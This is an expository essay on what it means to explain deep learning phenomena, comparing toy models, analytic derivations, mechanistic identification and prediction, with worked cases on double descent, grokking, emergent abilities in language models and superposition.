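# When a deep learning phenomenon counts as explained

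## Puzzling behaviours of neural networks and four ways to explain them

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works with neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on numbers that a computer adjusts automatically from examples. Engineers write the adjusting procedure but don't choose the final numbers, and the finished networks often surprise the people who built them. Many researchers have tried to explain these surprises, but they use the word "explain" for quite different things. Some have reproduced the surprising behaviour in a miniature network. Others have proved that it must happen under certain assumptions, found the parts of a real network that produce it, or predicted where it would appear next. A behaviour that has been explained in one of these senses can still be unexplained in another.

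### How a network trains

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of a thousand labels. It computes the output through layers of simple units. Most of its parameters are the strengths of the connections between these units, and large networks have billions of parameters. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) distinguish the parameters, which get their values during training, from what a programmer fixes beforehand: the number of layers, the learning procedure and its settings, and the loss function.

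The loss function summarizes the network's mistakes in one number, and lower is better. Training loss is that number on the examples the network trains on. Gradient descent, the standard training method, computes which direction to move each parameter to lower the training loss, moves them all slightly in those directions, and repeats. Each update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the parameters, $\nabla L$ is the slope of the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

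An example with one parameter shows how gradient descent works. Let the loss be $(\theta - 5)^2$ and start at $\theta = 0$, where the slope is −10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the next values are 1 and 1.8, and the sequence gradually approaches 5. With a learning rate of 1.1, the first step overshoots to 11, the second goes to −2.2, and each step ends farther from 5 than the one before.

A network could reach low training loss by memorising the answers, so researchers also measure test loss, which is the same number computed on examples the network has never trained on. When training loss keeps falling while test loss climbs, the network is overfitting. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) summarises the textbook expectation as a U-shaped curve of test error against model capacity. A model with too little capacity misses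 the pattern, a model with too much memorises the training labels, and test error is lowest somewhere in between.

### What researchers call a phenomenon

Deep learning researchers use the word "phenomena" for behaviours such as double descent and grokking. In double descent, test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as a model gets more parameters. In grokking, test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has become perfect. Jeffares and van der Schaar define a phenomenon as "interesting and unusual behavior observed in deep nets" that researchers can isolate and analyse, a definition they take from a 2019 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The behaviour must therefore be repeatable as well as surprising. Jeffares and van der Schaar limit their own subject to "edge cases", which go against intuition but seldom matter in practical systems.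 The workshop's definition has no such limit, so it also covers surprises in everyday training.

In one sense, every deep learning phenomenon already has a perfect explanation. Given a network's parameters and an input, a computer can calculate the value of every unit, the output, the loss, the gradient and the next update, and repeat this until training ends. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that this account predicts everything a network does at that level of detail but teaches us almost nothing. It provides no general principle that applies to other networks. People who ask why grokking happens want something other than the full calculation.

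### Four standards and a swaying bridge

Researchers have four main ways of supplying that something.

- Toy reproduction: the phenomenon appears in a toy model, a small artificial system that somebody built to show it with as few ingredients as possible.
- Analytic derivation: the phenomenon follows mathematically from stated assumptions, in a setting simple enough to solve.
- Mechanistic identification: researchers have found the parts and interactions that produce the phenomenon in a trained network, or in its training run, and have tested them by intervening.
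- Prediction of new cases: researchers have used the explanation to state beforehand, correctly, what happens in cases it was not built from.

A footbridge might stand still on quiet mornings but sway from side to side on busy afternoons. An engineer could build a toy reproduction of the sway by placing a row of ticking metronomes on a light board that rests on rollers. After a while the metronomes fall into step and the board rocks, moved by many small pushes, none of which was aimed at moving it.

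A colleague prefers pen and paper. Let $M$ be the mass of the deck, $x$ its sideways displacement, $K$ its stiffness and $c$ its damping, the drag that makes a wobbling deck settle. Assume that each of $N$ walkers, while keeping balance, on average pushes the deck in the direction in which it is already moving, with a force $k$ times its speed. Then

$$M\ddot{x} + (c - Nk)\,\dot{x} + Kx = 0.$$

A wobble dies away as long as $c$ is larger than $Nk$. Once $N$ passes $c/k$, the bracket turns negative and the wobble grows. If $c$ is 100 times $k$, then 99 walkers leave the bridge steady and 101 set it swaying. This is an analytic derivation, and it doesn't require the walkers to be in step.

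The board and the equation both produce swaying, but by different routes. To learn how the real bridge sways, somebody has to film the walkers' feet there, measure the forces and then intervene. They could give each walker headphones playing a different beat, so that no two walk in time. If the swaying stops, that supports the metronome explanation. If it continues, falling into step was at most a by-product. This kind of work leads to mechanistic identification. Before a second bridge opens, with twice the damping and similar pedestrians, the colleague can also put in writing that it will take about twice the crowd to move it. If it does, the equation has predicted a new case.

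### The philosophy behind the standards

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what counts as an explanation, and each standard has a counterpart in that argument. The modern debate starts with derivation. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) begin *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column first drops, then climbs. The glass warms first and expands, which makes more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does.

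On their account, every explanation has the form of this argument. The premises are general laws (how mercury and glass expand, how poorly glass conducts heat) and particular conditions (this tube, that water). The conclusion is the explanandum, the sentence that describes what happened. It must follow logically from the premises, the derivation must need the laws, and the premises must be testable and true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the premises be well confirmed. They decided against it because an explanation that later evidence overturned would then have been correct for a time, and they thought it better to say that it was never correct. Requiring true premises is awkward for theorists of deep learning, because they usually have to simplify the network to get a problem they can solve.

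A valid derivation from true laws can still fail to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the two standard counterexamples. In the first, one can validly derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, or the pole's height from the shadow and the angle, but only the derivation of the shadow's length is an explanation. In the second, a man regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes them gets pregnant, so one can validly derive that he won't, but the pills are not the reason.

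Both examples lack a cause, and the philosopher James Woodward has built an account of explanation around a test for causes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* presents it, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E, and would do so only through C. Sawing a metre off the flagpole shortens its shadow. But shortening the shadow with a second lamp doesn't change the pole, and taking the pills away from the man changes nothing.

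For Woodward, an explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", and it can answer more or fewer of them. He uses "invariance" for the range of interventions over which a relation continues to hold. For example, the law that a spring pulls back in proportion to its extension holds for moderate stretches but fails when the spring is pulled too far. For a claim about neural networks, the corresponding range is the set of learning rates, network sizes and datasets for which the claim stays true.

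Mechanistic identification applies the same test inside the system. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* applies to deep networks an account in which a mechanism consists of parts, their activities, and the organisation through which they jointly produce the behaviour. Tracing the parts doesn't show which of them matter to the behaviour. Woodward, in *Explanation*, illustrates this with an example from Christopher Hitchcock, in which a cue drives one billiard ball into another and leaves blue chalk on the first, some of which passes to the second on impact. Tracing the physical process from the cue to the final motion reveals both the momentum and the chalk. We must also ask what would happen without the chalk to see that only the momentum matters.

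The philosopher Carl Craver adds a distinction that is especially relevant to toy models. A how-possibly explanation describes parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon, with little evidence that the real system contains them. A how-actually explanation describes the components that do produce it. *When mechanistic models explain* illustrates the difference with two sticks marked in logarithmic scales, which can be used to multiply numbers but don't show how most people multiply. How-plausibly models fall between the two, and they vary in how well they fit what is already known about the parts. Craver also warns that verbs such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which are common in papers about neural networks, can stand in for a step that nobody understands yet.

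By Craver's standard, the metronomes on their board are only a how-possibly model until someone checks the walkers. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues describe a less strict view in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, a guide to the dispute over whether artificial networks explain vision in the brain. They note that some scholars tie explanation to understanding. For these scholars, a toy model that gives insight into how a system is organised explains it, even if the model is inaccurate. That view lets a researcher call a puzzle solved much earlier, but it also makes it hard to tell an insight from a persuasive wrong guess, which is a good reason to keep Craver's two labels apart.

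Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanation and prediction have the same logic and differ only in timing. In their view, an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have predicted the phenomenon, had it been available in time. Jeffares and van der Schaar ask for more than this hypothetical prediction. They argue that countless theories can describe a phenomenon after the fact, so fitting the data a theory was developed from is not enough to establish its value. The theory must also have predictive power beyond those data.

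Another account, from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, fits none of the four standards. Kitcher holds that science explains by deriving descriptions of many phenomena from as few patterns of argument as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how this account handles the flagpole, whose height can be derived from its shadow but isn't explained by it. We already have a pattern that derives any object's dimensions from how it originated and what has happened to it since. Adding a second pattern that derives dimensions from shadows would yield no new conclusions, and replacing the first pattern with it would leave out every object without a shadow. The account has trouble with Newton's laws, however, because they work equally well in both directions of time. Deriving the planets' present positions from their future ones is therefore just as unified as the reverse, but hardly anyone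 would call it an explanation.

Unification still matters, because an account of grokking could meet all four standards and have no bearing on anything else. The standard of predicting new cases comes closest to testing for breadth, but the new cases may all be of one kind. Jeffares and van der Schaar mainly demand breadth, and prefer "broad explanatory theories" to "narrow ad hoc hypotheses" that resolve a single puzzle.

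### How the standards come apart

An explanation can meet one standard without meeting the others. The derivation of the bridge equation is valid even if wind is the real cause of what the bridge does, but in that case the equation doesn't describe the real bridge. Theorems about simplified networks run the same risk. Each is true of the network it describes, but experiments are needed to show whether a full-sized network behaves the same way for the same reason.

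A mechanism can also leave part of a phenomenon unexplained. Rabiza describes how Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI analysed the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. They traced how units that respond to simple oriented stripes feed units for rough lines, which feed units for lines and early curves, which feed the curve detectors. This explains in detail how the trained network finds curves, but not why gradient descent arrived at this arrangement. The gap is general because, as Kästner and Crook stress, a network's working structure emerges in training rather than from the programmer's specification. Many phenomena, including grokking, occur during training, so a map of the finished network is at most part of their explanation.

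People can predict a phenomenon without understanding it at all. Craver gives the example of a rooster's daily rhythm, which predicts the sunrise. Another of his examples is Balmer's formula, $\lambda = 3645.6\,n^2/(n^2-4)$, which gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits in units of a ten-billionth of a metre. Setting $n = 3$ gives 6562, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line, but the formula doesn't explain why hydrogen emits light at that wavelength. Craver's main example is the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical impulse in a squid's nerve fibre. They based the equations partly on laws of physics and chemistry, and the equations predict many electrical features of nerve cells in many species. But Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had not explained the impulse, because they did not know what in the membrane produced it.

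*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites experiments in which Vafa and colleagues trained neural networks on planetary orbits. The networks predicted the planets' paths accurately, but when the researchers probed them, they found that the networks had not learned Newtonian mechanics.

For these reasons, the order of the four standards, from toy reproduction to prediction of new cases, is not a ranking. Meeting a later standard does not mean meeting the earlier ones, and which matters most depends on the purpose. Someone trying to stop this bridge from swaying needs to know the mechanism, while someone approving the next bridge needs a reliable prediction. Posner and colleagues similarly read the philosophical accounts as complementary views of explanation rather than successive replacements. Colaço and colleagues would also stop asking whether a model explains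 a given phenomenon, and ask instead how much explanatory information it provides. They compare this to the way a habit of eating ultra-processed food explains part of a person's weight but leaves a good deal unexplained.

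## Stating exactly what needs explaining

"Why does the footbridge sway?" is several questions in one. The number of walkers explains why it sways on busy afternoons rather than quiet mornings, and the deck's stiffness in each direction explains why it sways sideways rather than up and down. An engineer who has answered one question hasn't answered the other, and two engineers who answer different ones may think they disagree.

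The same thing happens with neural networks, so it helps to write down exactly what needs explaining before applying any of the four standards. The description should include what researchers observed, on which networks and data, how they measured it, and what they had expected instead.

### Double descent as first reported

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). In one experiment, they trained networks with a single layer of hidden units between input and output on 4,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They did not use regularisation, the general term for anything that pushes training towards simpler solutions, and they measured capacity by counting parameters.

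To fit its training data perfectly, a network needs roughly one parameter for each output on each example. With 4,000 examples and ten possible digits, that is 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. Test error peaked near this point, which researchers call the interpolation threshold, and fell again as the networks grew. So the finding to explain could be that, in one-hidden-layer networks trained without regularisation on 4,000 MNIST digits, test error peaks near 40,000 parameters and then falls, whereas the textbook curve would keep rising.

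Even this description omits a change in the training procedure at the threshold, where the peak appeared. Below the threshold, Belkin and colleagues started each network from the trained parameters of a smaller one, and above it they started from random values. They also tried random starting values at every size, which gave noisier results but still a recognisable double descent.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the effect in more modern networks and found that it depended on details not specified by the name "double descent". They trained ResNets, a standard family of image-recognition networks, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With clean labels, test error only levelled off around the threshold. When they gave 5% of the training images a random wrong label, a peak appeared. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, ResNets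 showed a peak even with clean labels, as did transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on translation. A small convolutional network trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels, without artificially varied copies of the images, showed the peak when the optimiser was Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, but not when it was the simpler stochastic gradient descent.

The same experiments also showed double descent over training time, in which a large network's test error falls, rises and falls again as training continues. In the settings tested, this happened only with added label noise. An explanation of the peak over model size on clean CIFAR-100 therefore may not explain the peak over training time.

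### Three claims in one curve

"Double descent" combines three claims: test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, it falls beyond the peak, and the largest models end up with lower test error than the best small one.

Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that the peak occurs because a model at the threshold has effectively only one way to fit the training data, so fitting even a few wrong labels ruins the rest of its predictions. A larger model can fit the data in many ways, so explaining the fall also requires saying what selects a good one. Belkin and colleagues' answer is that the fitting procedure selects for small coefficients, and more features make smaller coefficients possible. They illustrate this by fitting a curve through ten points. With 40 randomly generated features, the coefficients had an overall size of about 695 (on a scale adjusted for their number). With 4,000 features,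 it was about 159, and the curve was smoother.

None of this guarantees that the error will drop below its first minimum. Smooth functions must also suit the data, and whether they do depends partly on the digits or photographs themselves rather than on the network. Belkin and colleagues say only that large models "usually" beat the best small one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise says that double descent doesn't mean larger models always generalise better, since the curve depends on the noise, the features, the optimiser and the regularisation.

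In the experiments of *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024), larger models consistently had lower test error, even in cases where test error did not peak as model size grew.

Regularisation separates the claims more sharply. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, studied ridge regression, which fits a linear model while adding a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients. They assumed inputs that vary equally in all directions, and proved that with the best $\lambda$, neither more data nor a larger model ever raises the expected test error. When only the amount of data varies, the best value is

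$$\lambda = \frac{d\,\sigma^2}{\lVert \beta^* \rVert^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs, $\sigma$ the size of the noise and $\beta^*$ the true coefficients. In their example, with 500 inputs, noise of 0.5 and true coefficients of length 1, it is 125, however many examples there are.

They have no such proof for neural networks, but when they tuned the penalty in five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, test error fall almost steadily as the networks grew. The best penalty differed from one size to the next, so a researcher who uses a single setting throughout may still see a peak. They also construct a two-dimensional problem in which, even with the best tuning, error rises from below 8.157 with one training example to above 8.179 with two. This rise is only about 0.3%, but it rules out a general theorem that tuning always prevents error from rising.

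Tuning the penalty is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and it shows that the peak depends on weak regularisation. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the 2019 experiments, accordingly describes the effect as occurring in models trained without early stopping or regularisation. Early stopping, which means ending training once test error stops improving, usually removes the peak, though not for ResNets on clean CIFAR-100. Without a peak there is no second fall to explain, but large models still work well, and the disappearance of the peak does little to explain why.

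### Whether parameter count is the right axis

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that the horizontal axis in some double descent plots combines two different ways of adding parameters. They re-examined the experiments in which Belkin and colleagues had found double descent outside neural networks, starting with decision trees. A decision tree sorts examples into "leaves" by a series of yes-or-no questions. Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to one tree until it could grow no further, then added parameters by averaging more and more full-grown trees. Curth and colleagues varied the two separately. Error followed an ordinary U or L shape as they added leaves with the number of trees fixed, and adding trees with the number of leaves fixed only lowered it. The second descent began exactly where the original experiment switched from adding leaves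 to adding trees, and switching earlier moved the peak or removed it.

Curth and colleagues found a similar but less visible switch in linear regression. Once there are more features than the $n$ training examples, infinitely many solutions fit perfectly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest coefficients. They proved that choosing it is equivalent to condensing the features into $n$ combinations without using the labels, then fitting $n$ coefficients. Extra features past that point therefore improve the combinations without adding fitted coefficients. By controlling the number of fitted coefficients separately from the improvement of the combinations, they could move the peak or produce several.

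They also proposed a replacement for the parameter count. All these models predict with a weighted sum of the training labels. If $\hat{s}(x_j)$ is the list of weights for input $x_j$, the effective number of parameters on a set of $m$ inputs is

$$p = \frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lVert \hat{s}(x_j) \rVert^2 .$$

A method that averages the labels of the $k$ nearest training examples gives each a weight of $1/k$. The squared weights add up to $1/k$, so the effective number of parameters is $p = n/k$. With 10,000 training examples, copying the nearest label uses 10,000 effective parameters, and averaging the nearest hundred uses 100. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against $p$ measured on test inputs, the double descent curves for trees, boosting (which adds trees that correct earlier ones) and linear regression became U-shaped.

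This is convincing for trees, because averaging many trees is a different operation from growing one. It is less convincing for linear regression, where the switch follows from adding features and using the standard solution, not from a separate choice by the experimenter. Anyone who does that will still see the peak. The effective count also comes from the fitted model, so its fall beyond the threshold is a result of adding features and needs explaining too.

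*Deep Double Descent* had already proposed another axis, effective model complexity, which is the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. It increases with training time as well as model size. The peak still appears on this axis, close to the point where the complexity equals the number of training examples. Both axes are reasonable corrections to parameter count, but the puzzle disappears only on the first. Effective model complexity is also still informal, since Nakkiran and colleagues chose their cut-off for "almost no error" by rule of thumb and couldn't say how wide the troublesome region around the peak is.

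Curth and colleagues did not study deep networks, and it is an open question whether hidden axes explain the peak in those networks. Theorists have derived the curve for several simple models, but *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a review from November 2026, still calls a complete theoretical characterisation elusive.

"Why do deep networks show double descent when ordinary models don't?" is a bad question, because ordinary models show it too. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) demonstrates the effect in a linear model alongside a ResNet, and traces it back to work by the physicist Manfred Opper about three decades before it was named.

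### The separate features of grokking

Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022 and described it informally. Jeffares and van der Schaar trace how later papers added to that description. Researchers now consider a training run more typical of grokking if training accuracy is nearly perfect rather than middling, if test accuracy becomes good long after training accuracy does, and if test accuracy jumps abruptly.

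These features could have different causes. A network might reach 100% training accuracy and then improve on the test set slowly over a long period, without a jump. Another network's accuracy might jump on the training and test sets together, with no delay. Explaining why accuracy jumps therefore wouldn't explain why the jump comes so late. The jump may also depend largely on the measure, since Kumar and colleagues, whom Jeffares and van der Schaar cite, noted that grokking looks much less striking in plots of loss than in plots of accuracy.

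Grokking appears mainly on small algorithmic datasets, where a rule such as arithmetic with remainders determines every answer, and it weakens as the dataset grows. Researchers have produced it on other kinds of data by making the network's initial parameters much larger. According to Jeffares and van der Schaar, the known studies that skip this step report ordinary generalisation, and attempts up to 2025 to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed.

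So there should be at least two things to explain, one for small algorithmic tasks with ordinary starting values and one for other data with inflated starting values. A mechanism found in a network that does arithmetic bears directly only on the first. It may also explain the second, but that needs to be checked.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

A major dispute over what needs explaining concerns large language models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the abilities seemed to appear suddenly mostly because of how researchers scored the models.

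Suppose that a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is $p^5$, while the average number of wrong digits is $5(1-p)$. If $p$ rises in equal steps, the two measures look quite different:

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
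|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

Small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model with a 0.2% success rate will usually score zero on a hundred questions, so it will seem to lack the ability altogether.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong symbols, the improvement was smooth, and with more test questions even the small models did better than chance. Four models are few for judging the shape of a curve, but the re-scoring shows that the jump came at least partly from how the outputs were scored.

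Schaeffer and colleagues then turned to BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence, and over 92% of the abilities that an earlier researcher had marked as emergent appeared under two of them. One gives credit only for an answer that matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model rates the correct option highest. The 92% should be read with some caution, because a metric used for many tasks will appear in many claims, whether or not they are about emergence. Google's LaMDA models provide better evidence, because their jumps in performance disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice score with one based on the probability that the model gave the correct option.

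Several replies describe jumps that a change of metric doesn't remove, but they are not all about the same thing:

- Du and colleagues, whom *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes, plotted performance against pre-training loss instead of model size. They found a tipping point that remained under continuous metrics, and proposed to define emergence by loss.
- *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) presents a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. This is a clear case of emergence as Wei and colleagues defined it. It is a weaker objection to Schaeffer and colleagues, who were denying sharp and *unpredictable* changes, because a known minimum can be predicted.
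- *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in word length, vocabulary and other continuous measures of a model's text. They occur while a single model trains, though, and not between smaller and larger models.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, adds that training runs that differ only in their random seed can fall into two separate groups, so an average over many runs can look gradual even if individual runs don't. By November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, citing sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations. That seems right, and it means that the claim "emergence is a mirage" is too broad, as is the question it answers.

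### When dissolving a puzzle explains it

A puzzle is dissolved when correcting the measure, the axis or the setting makes it disappear. A smoother plot isn't enough to justify the correction, because stretching the horizontal axis can turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line, and an insensitive metric can hide a real change. The correction needs independent justification. It should also explain the original plot by showing how and when an unsurprising quantity produces the surprising result.

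Schaeffer and colleagues meet this demand for their arithmetic tasks. Their formula reproduces the jump, and they used it to predict the effects of longer answers and larger test sets. They also created apparent emergence in image networks by choosing harsh metrics. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which researchers fit a continuous measure on the smaller models, predict the model size at which the score on the harsh metric will jump, and compare that prediction with the actual result. A jump in the continuous measure itself would count against the metric explanation.

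Even if the jump comes from the choice of metric, that explains only why the plot looked surprising. Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the error on each token (a word or piece of a word) falls smoothly as models grow, and why it does so is a separate problem. The jump also still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right, such as a person adding up invoices, for whom 59% accuracy is much more useful than 3%, even if accuracy on each digit improved gradually.

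### Checks before explaining

Four checks catch most of these problems before anyone starts work on an explanation.

- Can other people reproduce the phenomenon, over several random seeds? Curth and colleagues first reproduced the published double descent curves, so their criticism applies to the same effect.
- In which settings does it appear, and in which does it fail to? The appendix of *Deep Double Descent* lists both. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, suggest that behaviours shared across many systems show which phenomena call for explanation.
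- Does it survive a change of metric or axis? Re-scoring saved outputs with a continuous measure costs little.
- Does it occur in networks that people use? Jeffares and van der Schaar note that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, perhaps because of regularisation. Belkin and colleagues give another possible reason for its absence in practice. ImageNet, a standard image collection, has about a million images in a thousand classes, so by their rule a network would need about a billion parameters to reach the threshold, more than many ImageNet networks had in 2018.

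## Reproducing the phenomenon in a toy model

Once the phenomenon is clearly defined, a toy model is often the quickest way to start explaining it, because it trains in minutes and its builder knows everything that went into it. If the phenomenon appears in the toy model, the model's ingredients are enough to produce it, so it doesn't require billions of parameters or real photographs. But a toy model provides only a how-possibly explanation, because the same phenomenon can have several sufficient causes and the model doesn't show which of them is present and active in a real network.

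For the metronomes that synchronized on their rolling board, the first step is to remove ingredients until the effect vanishes. If the metronomes stay out of sync when the board is clamped to the table, the moving board matters. The next step is to vary what remains, such as the weight of the board and the number of metronomes, to find the range over which the effect survives. The third step is to identify a signature that the real bridge should show if this explanation is right but not if a rival is. For example, the walkers' steps might gradually synchronize before the sway gets large. The last step is to look for that signature on the bridge.

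### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The best-known toy reproduction in deep learning concerns polysemantic neurons, which are hidden units that respond to unrelated things. In InceptionV1, the image-recognition network with the curve detectors, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are a problem for anyone who hopes to understand a network neuron by neuron, because that approach requires each neuron to have a single meaning.

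In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested one explanation of why some neurons respond to several features. A feature, roughly, is a property of the input that is useful to the network, such as a floppy ear in a photograph. They assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its hidden units' values. A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions, but for many more that are almost perpendicular. A network in superposition uses almost perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, others seem slightly present too. If there are more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features.

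*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is only one possible cause of it, though many people use the two terms interchangeably.

The toy network receives a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network must squeeze the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then rebuild it:

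$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

Here $W$ is a table of weights, $b$ is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error $\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$, where the importance $I_i$ makes some features count more than others.

One can work out the smallest case by hand, with two equally important features and a single hidden number. The network could store the first feature and ignore the second, always guessing the second one's average. Or it could store both, one as a positive number and the other as a negative one, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. The ReLU then recovers either feature perfectly as long as the other is absent, and they spoil each other only when both are present. If each is present with probability $p = 1 - S$, the expected errors are

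$$\text{ignoring one: } \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}, \qquad \text{storing both: } \frac{p^2}{3}.$$

When the features are always present, storing both gives four times the error of ignoring one. When each is present a tenth of the time, storing both gives an error of about 0.003 and ignoring one gives 0.031. The two errors are equal at $p = 4/7$, where the better arrangement switches abruptly from one to the other. Elhage and colleagues call this switch a phase change, and they saw it in trained networks as well as in their calculations.

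Larger versions behaved similarly. With 20 features and 5 hidden numbers, networks trained on dense data kept only the five most important features. As the features became rarer, the networks represented more of them, at first in opposite pairs like the one above. This never happened without the ReLU, however sparse the features were, or with the ReLU when the features were dense, so this model needs both the ReLU and sparse features.

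These networks have no neurons that could be polysemantic, because the hidden values don't pass through a ReLU. One could rotate them all and adjust the weights to match without changing what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer. Their last model also had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with only 40 neurons. When the features were dense, each neuron responded to one feature. When each feature was present 10% of the time, a few neurons were slightly mixed, and at 0.1% every neuron was highly mixed.

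### From the toy to real networks

So rare features, too few neurons and a ReLU are enough to produce polysemantic neurons. As evidence that real networks get theirs in the same way, Elhage and colleagues pointed to four matches with earlier observations, and called this agreement their "best validation": polysemantic neurons exist, they often share a layer with neurons that respond to a single feature, they are more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, and the first layer of neurons in language models is full of them.

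All four observations predate the model, so this is accommodation rather than prediction. The first two add little to the fact that the toy model shows the phenomenon. The other two are more interesting, but the model accounts for them only if features are rarer in those layers. That is plausible (floppy ears are rarer than edges), but nobody had measured it, and Elhage and colleagues listed the sparsity of real features among their open questions.

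Elhage and colleagues found a sign of superposition that can be measured without judging what a neuron means. As superposition formed, their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. If the same relationship holds in real networks, those that resist such attacks should have less superposition. But there are good explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition, and the researchers were hesitant to push the point. They also acknowledged that little might carry over from the toy networks to real ones. The toy networks arranged their features in pentagons, tetrahedra and other neat shapes, and the researchers thought this seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably in part a quirk of the toy model.

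Polysemantic neurons can also arise without a shortage of dimensions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which noise, or a penalty that favours sparse activity, produces them by accident. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions small networks that learned mixed solutions even though they had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

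Even so, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* calls the explanation "widely accepted", and researchers built a large programme on it. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Many groups turned to sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite a model's activity as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* is more careful than most and says superposition explains how polysemanticity "can happen".

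### What researchers found in the neurons in 2026

Some of the evidence that first made superposition seem likely came from 2019 work by Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah. The original example was a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could read it back out. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field, Cammarata included, had misread this evidence. The paper reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

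Retraining produced the more important result. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. This time 99–100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. They did not mix more unrelated features, which they should have done if networks mix features because they lack room.

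This directly tests the ingredient that matters most, and superposition did badly. "Toy Models of Superposition" hints at the reason. In its main experiments the features were independent, so a network could only keep a feature, drop it or mix it with an unrelated one. When Elhage and colleagues tried features that always occurred together, with room for only one of them, the network kept a blend of the two, which is much like a general car neuron. Real features are surely correlated, so the independence assumption was worth varying much further.

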